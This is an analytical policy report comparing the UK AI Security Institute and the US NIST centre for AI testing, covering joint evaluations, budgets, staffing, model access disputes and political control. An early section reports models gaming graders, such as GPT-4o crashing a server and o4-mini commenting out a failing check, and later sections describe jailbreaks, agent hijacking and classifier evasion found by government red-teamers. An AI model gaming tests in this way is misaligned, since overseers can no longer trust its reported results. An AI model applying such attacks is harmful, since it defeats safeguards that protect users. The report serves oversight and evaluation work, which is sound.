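NIST divides such cases into two types. In "solution contamination", the model finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't have access to. In "grader gaming", it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task. These are the shares of transcripts in which a model succeeded by cheating:

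| Benchmark | How the models cheated | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Finding flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looking up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Switching off checks to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench | Crashing the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

On one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a flaw that would send a server into an endless loop. It flooded the server with random data instead, and the scoring system recorded a success because the server had stopped responding. On a coding task, o4-mini was supposed to fix a bug that made a check fail, but it commented out the check instead. CAISI also acknowledges in its longer account that its staff had mistakenly left a Cybench answer in a configuration file, where agents found it.

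These rates count only successful cheating, so they are not directly comparable with the much higher rates in AISI's study, where models tried to cheat in 8% to 14% of runs. The NIST centre also found that attempts were much more common than successes. Every model it checked had tried to guess the flag on at least one of the 40 Cybench tasks, and none had guessed correctly.

The centre's figures are minimums, because its staff confirmed each reported success by hand but the tool may have missed others. The staff had collected the transcripts for other purposes, so the models hadn't all attempted the same tasks the same number of times. The results are good evidence that the loopholes exist, but they don't reliably show which company's models cheat most.

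They are also relevant to the DeepSeek evaluation, because Opus 4 was among the models that cheated successfully on CVE-Bench. An average rate of 4.8% is much too small to explain a 30-point lead, though Opus 4's rate could have been higher.

The centre advised other evaluators to close such loopholes, put clear rules in the prompt and agree on what agents may do in each benchmark. It also recommended using AI tools to read transcripts since, as NIST notes, spot checks may miss behaviour this rare. The centre's own testing improved this guidance because its staff could tell others to look for what they had found in their own results.

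### Budget

The centre did all this on $10 million a year, which Congress appropriated in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

It also had a $10 million loan for fiscal years 2025 and 2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects across the federal government. If spread evenly, the loan provided about $5 million a year, which IFP, a Washington think tank, includes in its total of about $15 million for 2026. IFP wants Congress to spend much more on the centre, and estimates that even a minimal version of the centre's present duties would cost $26 million a year.

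Two published comparisons of the centre's funding with AISI's seem to conflict. In July 2026, Transformer reported that AISI had almost six times the centre's funding. In November, the Associated Press reported that AISI's budget was about eight times the centre's, in an article also published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Most of the difference comes from the loan. AISI's £66 million a year is worth about $89 million at the exchange rate the New York Times used in May. That is almost six times the $15 million Transformer counted as the centre's funding, and 8.9 times the $10 million appropriation, which is all the Associated Press counted. The second comparison puts the centre's funding closer to one-ninth of AISI's than one-eighth, but a different exchange rate or an older figure for AISI's budget could account for the rest.

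Both comparisons are about right for their dates. The loan covered the period up to 30 September 2026, so $10 million is the better figure for November. Neither ratio includes the further £120 million that the British government promised AISI in October, or AISI's access to public supercomputers.

### Headcount and senior staff

The centre's size is harder to establish. Transformer reported that AISI had more than three times as many staff. If that counts all of AISI's staff, about 200, the centre had fewer than 67.

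The budget suggests a lower number. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee, including overheads, at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and $10 million for 28, with nothing left for computing. Junior staff cost less, and people on loan from other agencies may cost the centre nothing, so it could have somewhat more staff than this. A few dozen is a reasonable estimate.

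According to Transformer, the NIST centre is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work at OpenAI on aligning models with human intentions. A few people like him can design better tests than a much larger office without them. But they can't run as many tests at once, and demand tends to peak when several companies release models in the same month.

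### Federal pay and tours of duty

Most American federal employees are on the General Schedule, a pay table with 15 grades. The top step of the highest grade, GS-15, paid $195,200 in Washington in 2025. That almost exactly equals AISI's technical pay ceiling of £145,000, without accounting for pensions and living costs.

According to IFP, NIST also has special senior scientific and technical posts that pay more than GS-15, and it can use the "excepted service", federal jobs filled outside the usual competitive process. Tim Fist told a House committee that NIST had flexible hiring powers and relatively high pay scales. In principle, then, NIST can pay a leading researcher more than AISI's top technical grade does.

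Using these powers takes money, and one employee at IFP's average cost takes up 3.5% of a $10 million appropriation. With overheads at the same rate, an AISI researcher on £145,000 takes up about 0.4% of AISI's budget. AISI can afford to hire a few expensive specialists who might prove useful, whereas the NIST centre has to give up something else for each one.

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a similar argument to the House science committee in July 2026. He said it was hard to recruit people to government, and harder still to recruit testing experts who could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the centre to attract talented people for "tours of duty", which he said required resources. His testimony matters because he was a senior official of the administration that had proposed the centre's budgets, and had no obvious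 reason to complain that they were too small.

The centre can also borrow staff. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies take people on temporary assignment from outside bodies such as universities, and other agencies can lend employees without charge. IFP regards these arrangements as stopgaps that couldn't support even a minimal version of the centre. They also depend on another employer being willing to spare someone.

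Tours of duty, like AISI's 24-month contracts, make it hard to retain knowledge, especially in a small team. Four departures from a staff of 40 would remove a tenth of the centre, while AISI would have to lose 20 people to lose the same share. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that staff had left the centre, without saying how many, and that it had no permanent leader. The White House had also removed an earlier director within days of his appointment in April. A researcher considering giving up a company salary for two years at the centre could reasonably wonder whether the job would last that long.

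The centre will have to keep replacing its tests. By July 2026 it had reclassified Cybench and CVE-Bench as "historical" benchmarks, about nine months after it used them to compare DeepSeek with American models. GPT-5.5 had scored 100% on one of its mathematics tests. These results cast doubt on IFP's view that good tests can run for years without major changes, and that the centre could therefore hire many engineers at first to build them and later move those engineers to other work. The centre can't keep replacing its tests if the people who build them leave faster than it can hire.

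## What do the results show where both bodies tested the same models?

AISI and the NIST centre have tested several of the same models. These cases are the nearest thing to a controlled comparison between them. But the two bodies usually ran different tests, so a difference in scores may come from the tests.

The UK institute and NIST's centre, then called US AISI, came closest to a like-for-like trial in October and November 2024, when they and Singapore's safety institute ran the same three benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. According to US AISI, the aim was to learn how to test together. The partners already thought at least two of the benchmarks were too easy for leading models, so the results are of little use in judging who tests better.

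### The joint tests of 2024

That autumn, the two bodies also tested two models before their release: Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. In this joint testing, each body ran its own tests during a short period of access, and the two discussed methods and how to interpret the results. They gave the developers their initial findings before release.

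The scores below come from two reports by US AISI and UK AISI, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. "Best other" is the highest score among the older models that the same body tested for comparison. Most scores are the percentage of tasks solved. In the AI development test, 0% means the model made no improvement to a machine-learning system and 100% means it matched the best human improvement.

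| Test | Tester | Sonnet | Best other | o1 | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, 40 public challenges | NIST centre | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, apprentice level | AISI | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| AI development | NIST centre | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | AISI | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | AISI | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The hacking results are not good evidence of a real difference between the new Sonnet and the best older model, because the gap was a single challenge in each body's tests. The NIST centre found the new Sonnet slightly worse, with 13 of 40 challenges solved against 14 for the best older model. AISI found it slightly better, with five of 14 apprentice-level challenges solved against four for the old Sonnet.

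The two bodies disagree about o1. The NIST centre found that it solved 18 challenges, four more than the best older model. It solved every challenge that any older model had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had solved. If o1 were no better than the best older model, the chance of all four differences favouring o1 would be about one in 16, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

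UK AISI found no such advantage. Its apprentice-level score for o1 is 36% in the online summary but 46% in the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), and the higher figure would put o1 level with the best older model. On easier challenges o1 did worse, solving 79% compared with the older model's 90%. The most likely explanation is that o1 was unusually good at cryptography and the US set of challenges gave it more chance to show this. Either tester's results alone would have given the public a misleading picture of o1.

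The version of o1 that the two bodies tested also had trouble using tools and formatting its output. Both bodies adapted their software to help it recover from errors, but they warned that a better-tuned version might score higher. These problems may partly explain its poor result in software engineering.

The bodies differed most in where their tests came from. The NIST centre used public benchmarks in every area. AISI had written or commissioned many of its own tests, including 32 of its 47 hacking challenges and all its software and reasoning tasks, so memorised answers were less likely to inflate its scores. AISI had also started testing this family of models earlier. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* quotes Anthropic's Jack Clark saying that AISI tested the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

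AISI also had people work alongside Sonnet. Testers took hacking challenges that the model had failed alone and gave it hints or corrected individual steps, to find the smallest amount of human help it needed to succeed (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). This is closer than automatic scoring to how a criminal might use a model, but it requires skilled staff to work with the model.

The NIST centre got some expert help from other agencies. For o1, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the hacking tests and judged how realistic the challenges were. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. The centre's own staff still ran the tests, by then using AISI's Inspect software for the hacking challenges.

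Only the NIST centre, the smaller of the two bodies, published results on biology. AISI withheld its findings on both models. The NIST centre gave Sonnet multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark. Sonnet did much worse than human experts on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, and about as well as they did on data tables. It did slightly better than the experts on DNA and protein sequences when it could use specialist software.

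Both bodies tested Sonnet's safeguards but not o1's. The NIST centre used public jailbreaks, AISI used public and private ones, and both got past the safeguards in most cases. Public jailbreaks were therefore enough at that time to show that the safeguards were weak.

### What the companies reported in 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their work with both bodies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is more useful for comparison because it describes each body's findings separately.

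The NIST centre examined ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer on a user's behalf. The centre's team had early access and later attacked the released version. They found two new security flaws that, in some circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. The team first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless, but they then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, and the full sequence worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

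AISI worked on the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, starting in May 2025. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the internal models that monitor for misuse. AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened the system, and AISI attacked it again. The teams met roughly every week until GPT-5's release in August.

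AISI submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product's configuration, fixed faults in how it enforced its policies, and trained some classifiers further. AISI judged that the safeguards had become much stronger. By the end, an attacker developing a universal jailbreak would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the account before the jailbreak was finished.

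AISI made more than a dozen reports and the NIST centre found two flaws, but these counts don't measure how much each body did. The two were working on different problems, and an attack that takes over someone's computer may matter more than several smaller weaknesses. OpenAI's account is better evidence of the kind of work each could do. The NIST centre's staff could carry out original attack research themselves, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that NIST only convenes. AISI could keep attacking a system for several months while it was being changed.

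Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the company's filters, called Constitutional Classifiers. Both bodies tested several versions, including on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Government testers found ways to disguise harmful requests and to mislead the filters with false claims about the context. They also built a system that improved attacks automatically.

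Anthropic patched some of the flaws and improved its detection of disguised requests. It restructured its safeguards in response to one jailbreak, because a patch would have stopped only that attack. But Anthropic credits "government red-teamers" as a group, so readers can't tell from its account which body found which flaw.

The two bodies divided the credit differently. CAISI (2025) attributed the companies' improvements to its own research and evaluations, which it said it had done with AISI. OpenAI had credited AISI alone for the work on biological safeguards. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* praised the collaboration and didn't claim particular findings.

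### How much do credits in system cards prove?

Developers describe a model's tests and safeguards in a system card. According to Transformer, the cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit AISI, but not the NIST centre, with finding vulnerabilities. That would suggest that AISI had moved well ahead of the centre by 2026. But this is one outlet's reading of the cards, and Transformer doesn't say how many vulnerabilities there were, how serious they were, or what each body had agreed to test.

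Even an accurate count of credits would be a weak measure, because companies choose what to include. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions that both bodies tested the model but leaves out their results. A count of findings in that card would be zero for both bodies, although their joint report on o1 runs to more than 30 pages.

The count also depends on the type of work. Attacking safeguards reveals vulnerabilities, while measuring hacking ability produces scores. If AISI attacked a model's safeguards and the NIST centre measured its hacking ability, only AISI would appear in a list of vulnerabilities, however good the centre's work was.

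Classified findings don't appear in the cards, and other results stay unpublished for bureaucratic reasons. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former leader of AI diplomacy at the State Department, recounts that the NIST centre tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. The results then stayed inside the government for months while the Commerce Department's leaders failed to decide what to do with them.

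The count of zero could also be due to chance. If the NIST centre had found three flaws in these models, and each independently had an even chance of appearing in a card under the centre's name, there would be a one-in-eight chance that none appeared.

Companies also choose what to say about AISI, and AISI also keeps secrets. So if Transformer's reading is right, the difference between the two bodies still needs explaining. AISI may have found more, which would be unsurprising with over three times the staff. It may have done more of the kind of work that companies credit, or the centre's findings may have been secret more often. We can't tell from the cards which of these explanations is right.

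OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that reports on frontier evaluations increasingly need to disclose the system tested, the tools it could use, the testers' methods and resources, and how the testers checked their results. With those details for each body, a reader could begin to compare the two bodies' work.

### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

Both bodies have tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Neither body needed the developers' permission, so differences in access can't explain differences in their results.

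Both bodies estimated how far each model was behind the American frontier by finding an older American model of similar ability and comparing release dates. CAISI, the NIST centre, gave its estimates in its evaluations of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI gave its estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which it published in July 2026.

| Model | Tester | Ability | Comparable model | Lag |
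|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | NIST centre | Overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | NIST centre | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Long network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | NIST centre | Overall | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
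| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Long network attack | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI and the NIST centre both concluded that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. AISI used 70 of its own short tasks and gave the model five attempts at each. The NIST centre used ExploitBench and 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. Because the tasks were different, the shared result is unlikely to be a quirk of either set.

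AISI and the NIST centre disagree less about DeepSeek V4 Pro than their estimates of its lag behind the frontier, five months and eight months, suggest. AISI's estimate covers only short hacking tasks, whereas the centre's also covers software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. AISI's longer test, a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", gives a result closer to the centre's. V4 did worse on it than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that wasn't at the frontier of hacking even when it came out. V4's lag on that test must therefore have been more than seven months, so AISI's headline range of "4 to 7 months" for both models understates V4's lag.

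AISI tested hacking in more depth, using a long attack as well as short tasks. The NIST centre used one hacking benchmark for V4 and estimated the score from a sample of the challenges. AISI could also compare the result with its earlier measurements, which put open-weight models released between January and September 2025 6 to 10 months behind closed models. If the lag has really shrunk, companies have less time to fix their systems before criminals can download a model as capable as today's best closed ones.

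The NIST centre's work was broader than AISI's. AISI warned readers not to draw conclusions about anything except hacking. The centre's report on GLM-5.2 also covered agent hijacking and biological safeguards. The centre also checked the developer Z.ai's claim that the model ranked between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. On the centre's private PortBench test, the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

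The two bodies reached different results on cost, but both can be right because they compared V4 with different models. AISI compared it with Opus 4.5, a leading model that was about as good at hacking. On tasks that both models solved every time, V4 cost $0.28 a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. The NIST centre had compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap model, and found no such gap.

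The NIST centre published its V4 results on 1 May 2026, more than two months before AISI published its own. It published its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, a month after the model's release (CAISI, 2026). Just Security counted five reports by the centre on Chinese open-weight models between January 2025 and August 2026. AISI had tested such models internally in 2025, but its July article was its first public analysis of how far they trailed the frontier. AISI's much larger budget therefore hadn't produced an earlier or longer public record on open-weight models.

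The two bodies tested Kimi K3 together later that month, and NIST published the results a week after the model's release. On AISI's network range, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it scored 32%, above GLM-5.2's 24% but below the leading American models.

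GLM-5.2 had scored only 21% on the same benchmark in the centre's own report two weeks earlier, and NIST gave no reason for the change. A three-point gap between two models on this test could easily come from differences in set-up.

The two bodies ran only some of their hacking tests on Kimi K3 because of how the model was hosted. Moonshot hadn't yet published the model's parameters, and AISI planned to give it the same tests as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro once the parameters were public.

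## Who decides which models each body may test?

The developer of a closed model decides who may test it, because both AISI and the NIST centre rely on voluntary agreements. But most leading developers are American, and in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked two of them to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested those models.

### What a developer agrees to

A developer and a government tester have to settle which version of a model the tester gets. This version is often a snapshot, a copy saved during development. In 2025 Anthropic gave AISI an early snapshot of a model, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Outside testers sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings, which the company could try to reproduce and compare with its own work on the snapshots and the final versions. The comparison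 matters because developers may keep training a model after saving a snapshot, which can remove faults or introduce new ones before release.

They also have to agree on which safeguards the developer will reduce or switch off for the tests and how long the tester may use the model.

The time allowed for testing has varied a lot. AISI and the NIST centre had only a short period with each model in their joint tests of 2024, but AISI worked on OpenAI's biological safeguards from May to August 2025. AISI has also described a more ambitious approach, testing a model at intervals throughout its life, including during training if the model overtook the previous best. Companies would then have to give testers access long before the model was finished.

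AISI and the developer both want confidentiality. Anthropic says it doesn't store the content of external evaluations, which protects AISI's secret questions, but AISI can't easily verify this from outside the company. The developer doesn't want competitors to learn about an unreleased product, or hackers to learn about a flaw before it is fixed.

Developers and AISI can each refuse or limit testing. A developer can withhold a model, offer it too late for serious testing, or provide only the public version with every safeguard switched on. AISI can decide that a model isn't worth its staff's time, and it paused its own riskiest cyber tests after the incident of July 2026. But AISI needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model, and the developer can release the model without an AISI test.

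### The agreements on each side

The AI Security Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, says its access rests on "long-standing arrangements" with the major developers. The institute has also signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind to expand their collaboration. Such memorandums usually record the parties' intentions, and courts can't normally enforce them. A company can also collaborate on research without giving access to its next model.

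The NIST centre signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. The agreements covered joint safety assessments and research on reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, for a total of five developers. The new agreements let government evaluators test models before and after release, including in classified settings.

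NIST also renegotiated its earlier partnerships. Edwards reports that the aim was to align them with directives from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and with President Trump's AI Action Plan. The terms can therefore change when the government's priorities change, even if the companies are content with them.

AISI's arrangements and the centre's look similar on paper. Both are voluntary, include unreleased models, and have given testers versions with fewer safeguards. The events of 2026 revealed a difference that doesn't depend on how the arrangements are worded.

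### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

In June 2026, Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of its latest Mythos and Fable models to every country and to all foreign nationals, wherever they were. He feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might deploy them, according to a Reuters report based on a copy of his letter (teiss, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Anthropic took the models off the world market for several weeks, but AISI was running Mythos 5 in its own tests by 25 July.

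On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners in Project Glasswing, an industry group it had formed around the first Mythos model. The company said only a set of American organisations had access. It added that it was working with the US government to include more partners in the US and abroad as soon as possible, as enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* reports.

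By 9 September, the Financial Times had reported, citing unnamed British officials, that AISI didn't get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release. It was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI until after launch, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Some people in Whitehall suspected that Anthropic had acted at Washington's request, but they had no confirmation, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

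De Zoete then confirmed in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, that according to Anthropic no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, as Kelly reports. He also said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and still had early access to "some of" the world's most capable models. That wording is accurate, but it doesn't rule out that AISI lacks access to other models too.

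Anthropic's restriction covered every foreign organisation, not only British ones. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 that week after months of talks, but it didn't have Mythos 5.1 either. A lawyer quoted by TNW blamed Britain's regulation of online speech for the decision, but that doesn't easily explain why Anthropic also restricted organisations in other countries.

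### The White House request

On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. According to CNA, Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* adds that the request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director.

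A British official, also anonymous, confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story appeared in Business Standard. The White House and Anthropic didn't reply to Bloomberg, and OpenAI declined to comment. The British government said only that it continued to work closely with the United States and both companies. Since the report has sources in both governments, the White House very likely made some such request, but its date and exact terms are much less certain.

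The senior American official explained that the government wanted to review new models and make sure American systems were secure before partners received them. This is sensible if a model can find unknown flaws in government software, because officials would want time to repair them. The official also said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". But only weeks earlier, AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Either American agencies had finished reviewing Astra first, or the administration hadn't applied the policy as consistently as the official claimed.

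The White House was reportedly asking for a delay rather than a permanent ban, but a delay can still prevent AISI from testing a model before deployment. Suppose a company finishes a model four weeks before launch. If American testers need three of those weeks, AISI gets one, which may be enough for automated tests but not for a long search for jailbreaks. If the Americans need five weeks, AISI gets the model a week after launch.

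LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that the White House's request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, while Mint says only that Anthropic "appears" to have followed the request. Mint's wording is better because Anthropic had restricted the model more than three weeks before Politico's report, and we don't know when the White House first asked. Still, Anthropic said it was coordinating wider access with the US government, which makes American influence plausible.

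The evidence that OpenAI withheld anything is weaker, because British ministers never confirmed any loss of access beyond Mythos 5.1.

### Access returns

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request. American developers could again give AISI early access without going against the administration's wishes, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Trump's representatives and the two companies didn't immediately comment. LBC, also citing the Telegraph, credits the change to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister.

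Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days. This figure is exactly the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so it probably measures how long the public knew about the restriction, rather than how long it lasted. The Telegraph's report came 40 days after the release of Mythos 5.1.

The next day, Narayan said on the record that AISI's scientists were testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express noted that the announcement didn't name all the models. Narayan's statement is good evidence that AISI had access to a leading new American model, but it doesn't prove that the White House had changed its mind, because Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but he didn't claim to have a lasting solution. He said a country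 that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Better evidence about OpenAI came on 1 December, when AISI published its tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI ran both without the usual safeguards. Ordinary customers don't get OpenAI's models in that form. AISI also planned to run the test on other companies' models. The public evidence about Anthropic is thinner. AISI's October experiments used Mythos 5, which it already had in July.

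### Why the developers' nationality matters

In September, AISI couldn't test Mythos 5.1, even though it still had its budget, its testing teams, and the same cyber ranges and software as in August. Its staff could still download any open-weight model. Model access is the one part of evaluation capacity that the British government can't provide by spending more money.

As far as anyone has reported, the companies didn't have to obey the White House's request. But Anthropic had already lost its foreign customers for several weeks in June because of an order from the same administration, which gave it good reason to take the request seriously. The British government could make no comparable threat, and Narayan had to win the access back by persuasion.

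The memorandum with Google DeepMind only partly solves this problem. DeepMind is based in London, so British ministers may have more influence over it than over a company based entirely in California. But Google owns it, and the US government could put pressure on Google.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects the problem to get worse. He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that it may see a British-led network of testers as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "unserious". This goes too far, because the White House reportedly gave way within weeks and AISI doesn't need American permission to work on open-weight models. But Narayan conceded much of McBride's argument in the remark about permanence.

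The NIST centre, by contrast, is short of staff and money, but it belongs to the department whose Secretary suspended Anthropic's exports in June, and the US government is a potential customer for every American developer. A company that refused to work with the centre would have to consider how the rest of the government might react.

This influence belongs to Lutnick and the White House, not to the centre's staff. Political leaders can use it to get models for the centre, but also for purposes that have little to do with testing. Early access is also less useful to a body that lacks the people to use it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that AISI has more overall capacity than the centre. If American agencies test first and AISI has to wait, the best-equipped government evaluator may get the least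 time, although specialists from other US agencies could make up some of the difference in capacity.

### Should companies have a legal duty to provide models?

British politicians were discussing compulsion before the dispute over Mythos 5.1. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about the attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face. She asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) said that ministers were keeping the "full range of potential interventions" under consideration.

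By the end of November, the UK government still hadn't decided to make testing compulsory. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

The main argument for voluntary access is that it encourages companies to be candid. In 2025, OpenAI let AISI see unfinished safeguards, though no law required it to. Parliament could require a company to hand over a model, but it would be hard to write a law that makes engineers volunteer their doubts. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the British government says AISI's close relationships with developers have enabled it to help fix problems. If the companies saw AISI as an enforcer, their lawyers might advise them to share only what the law required.

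Voluntary agreements can also give evaluators more access than a cautious legislator would ask for. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give four private evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, access to material such as model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needed. But ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI did this under political pressure after attacks by its agents, and the company linked the plan to its commitments under a White House accord. This suggests that companies grant more access when they expect governments to act if they don't.

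Agreements are also faster than legislation. A company and a tester can agree on new terms in days, whereas Parliament would have to define which models a law covers and might soon need to revise the definition. AISI started work without waiting for legislation.

Supporters of a legal duty can reply that it would set a minimum, and companies could still offer more. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, says that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth". A duty would also make evaluators more independent, since they could publish a harsh report without fear of losing access to the company's next model. And it would cover companies that know their safeguards are weak, which have the most to lose from an outside test and so are the least likely to volunteer.

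Some people in the industry also want legal requirements. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the technology company Datactic, argues that Britain "shouldn't need their permission" and should consider making transparency a condition of operating there, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed principles for AI legislation in November that included testing, auditing and independent evaluators. His proposal makes it harder to argue that developers would never accept compulsory testing, though it doesn't endorse an unlimited right for AISI to demand models.

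A law that only required companies to provide their models before release would achieve little, because a company could give AISI the public version, with every safeguard on, the night before launch. A useful law would have to specify which version the company must provide, how many weeks before release, and which safeguards should be on. It would also have to protect the company's secrets and let a developer object if the tester's own security was poor. Such an objection would have some basis, since AISI's agents attacked real software developers in July.

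Jurisdiction is the harder problem for Britain. Parliament could require testing before a model is sold in the United Kingdom, but Anthropic wasn't offering Mythos 5.1 to British customers, so the requirement wouldn't have applied. If Parliament demanded the model anyway while the US government prohibited its export, Anthropic would have to break one country's law, and it has far more to lose in the United States. A developer might also delay its British launch to avoid the requirement, but it would lose sales. The requirement could still work for widely sold models such as Opus 5.5, as long as the US government didn't object.

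The US Congress could require American developers to provide their models for testing, and they couldn't escape this duty by staying out of a foreign market. The NIST centre would need many more staff to do the testing. If companies had to wait for the centre's approval before releasing a model, a few dozen people could hold up the whole industry. Congress could avoid this by not giving the centre the power to block releases.

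An American law wouldn't give AISI any models unless the US government agreed to share them. On balance, a British duty to share models with AISI would be worth having for models on sale in Britain, mainly because AISI could then criticise a developer without risking its access. But the duty probably wouldn't have got AISI an early copy of Mythos 5.1 in September, when Britain also needed the US government's consent.

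## Who controls what each body publishes and who leads it?

Politicians and their appointees have the final say over both bodies, because no law protects either body's leaders or its right to publish. In 2026, American officials removed one head of the NIST centre and restricted its reports. British ministers could do much the same to AISI, but nobody has reported that they have.

### The American record of 2026

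In April, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre. He lost the job after four days. A Commerce official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House wanted Burns out once officials realised he had worked for Anthropic.

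The Post's version is plausible because the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk. A recent Anthropic employee would also have had a conflict of interest when testing Anthropic's models, but the department didn't give that as its reason. It replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

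In May, the Commerce Department removed the notice of the centre's three new testing agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer. There is no sign that the agreements ended, but the notice was one of the few official statements of what the companies had agreed to.

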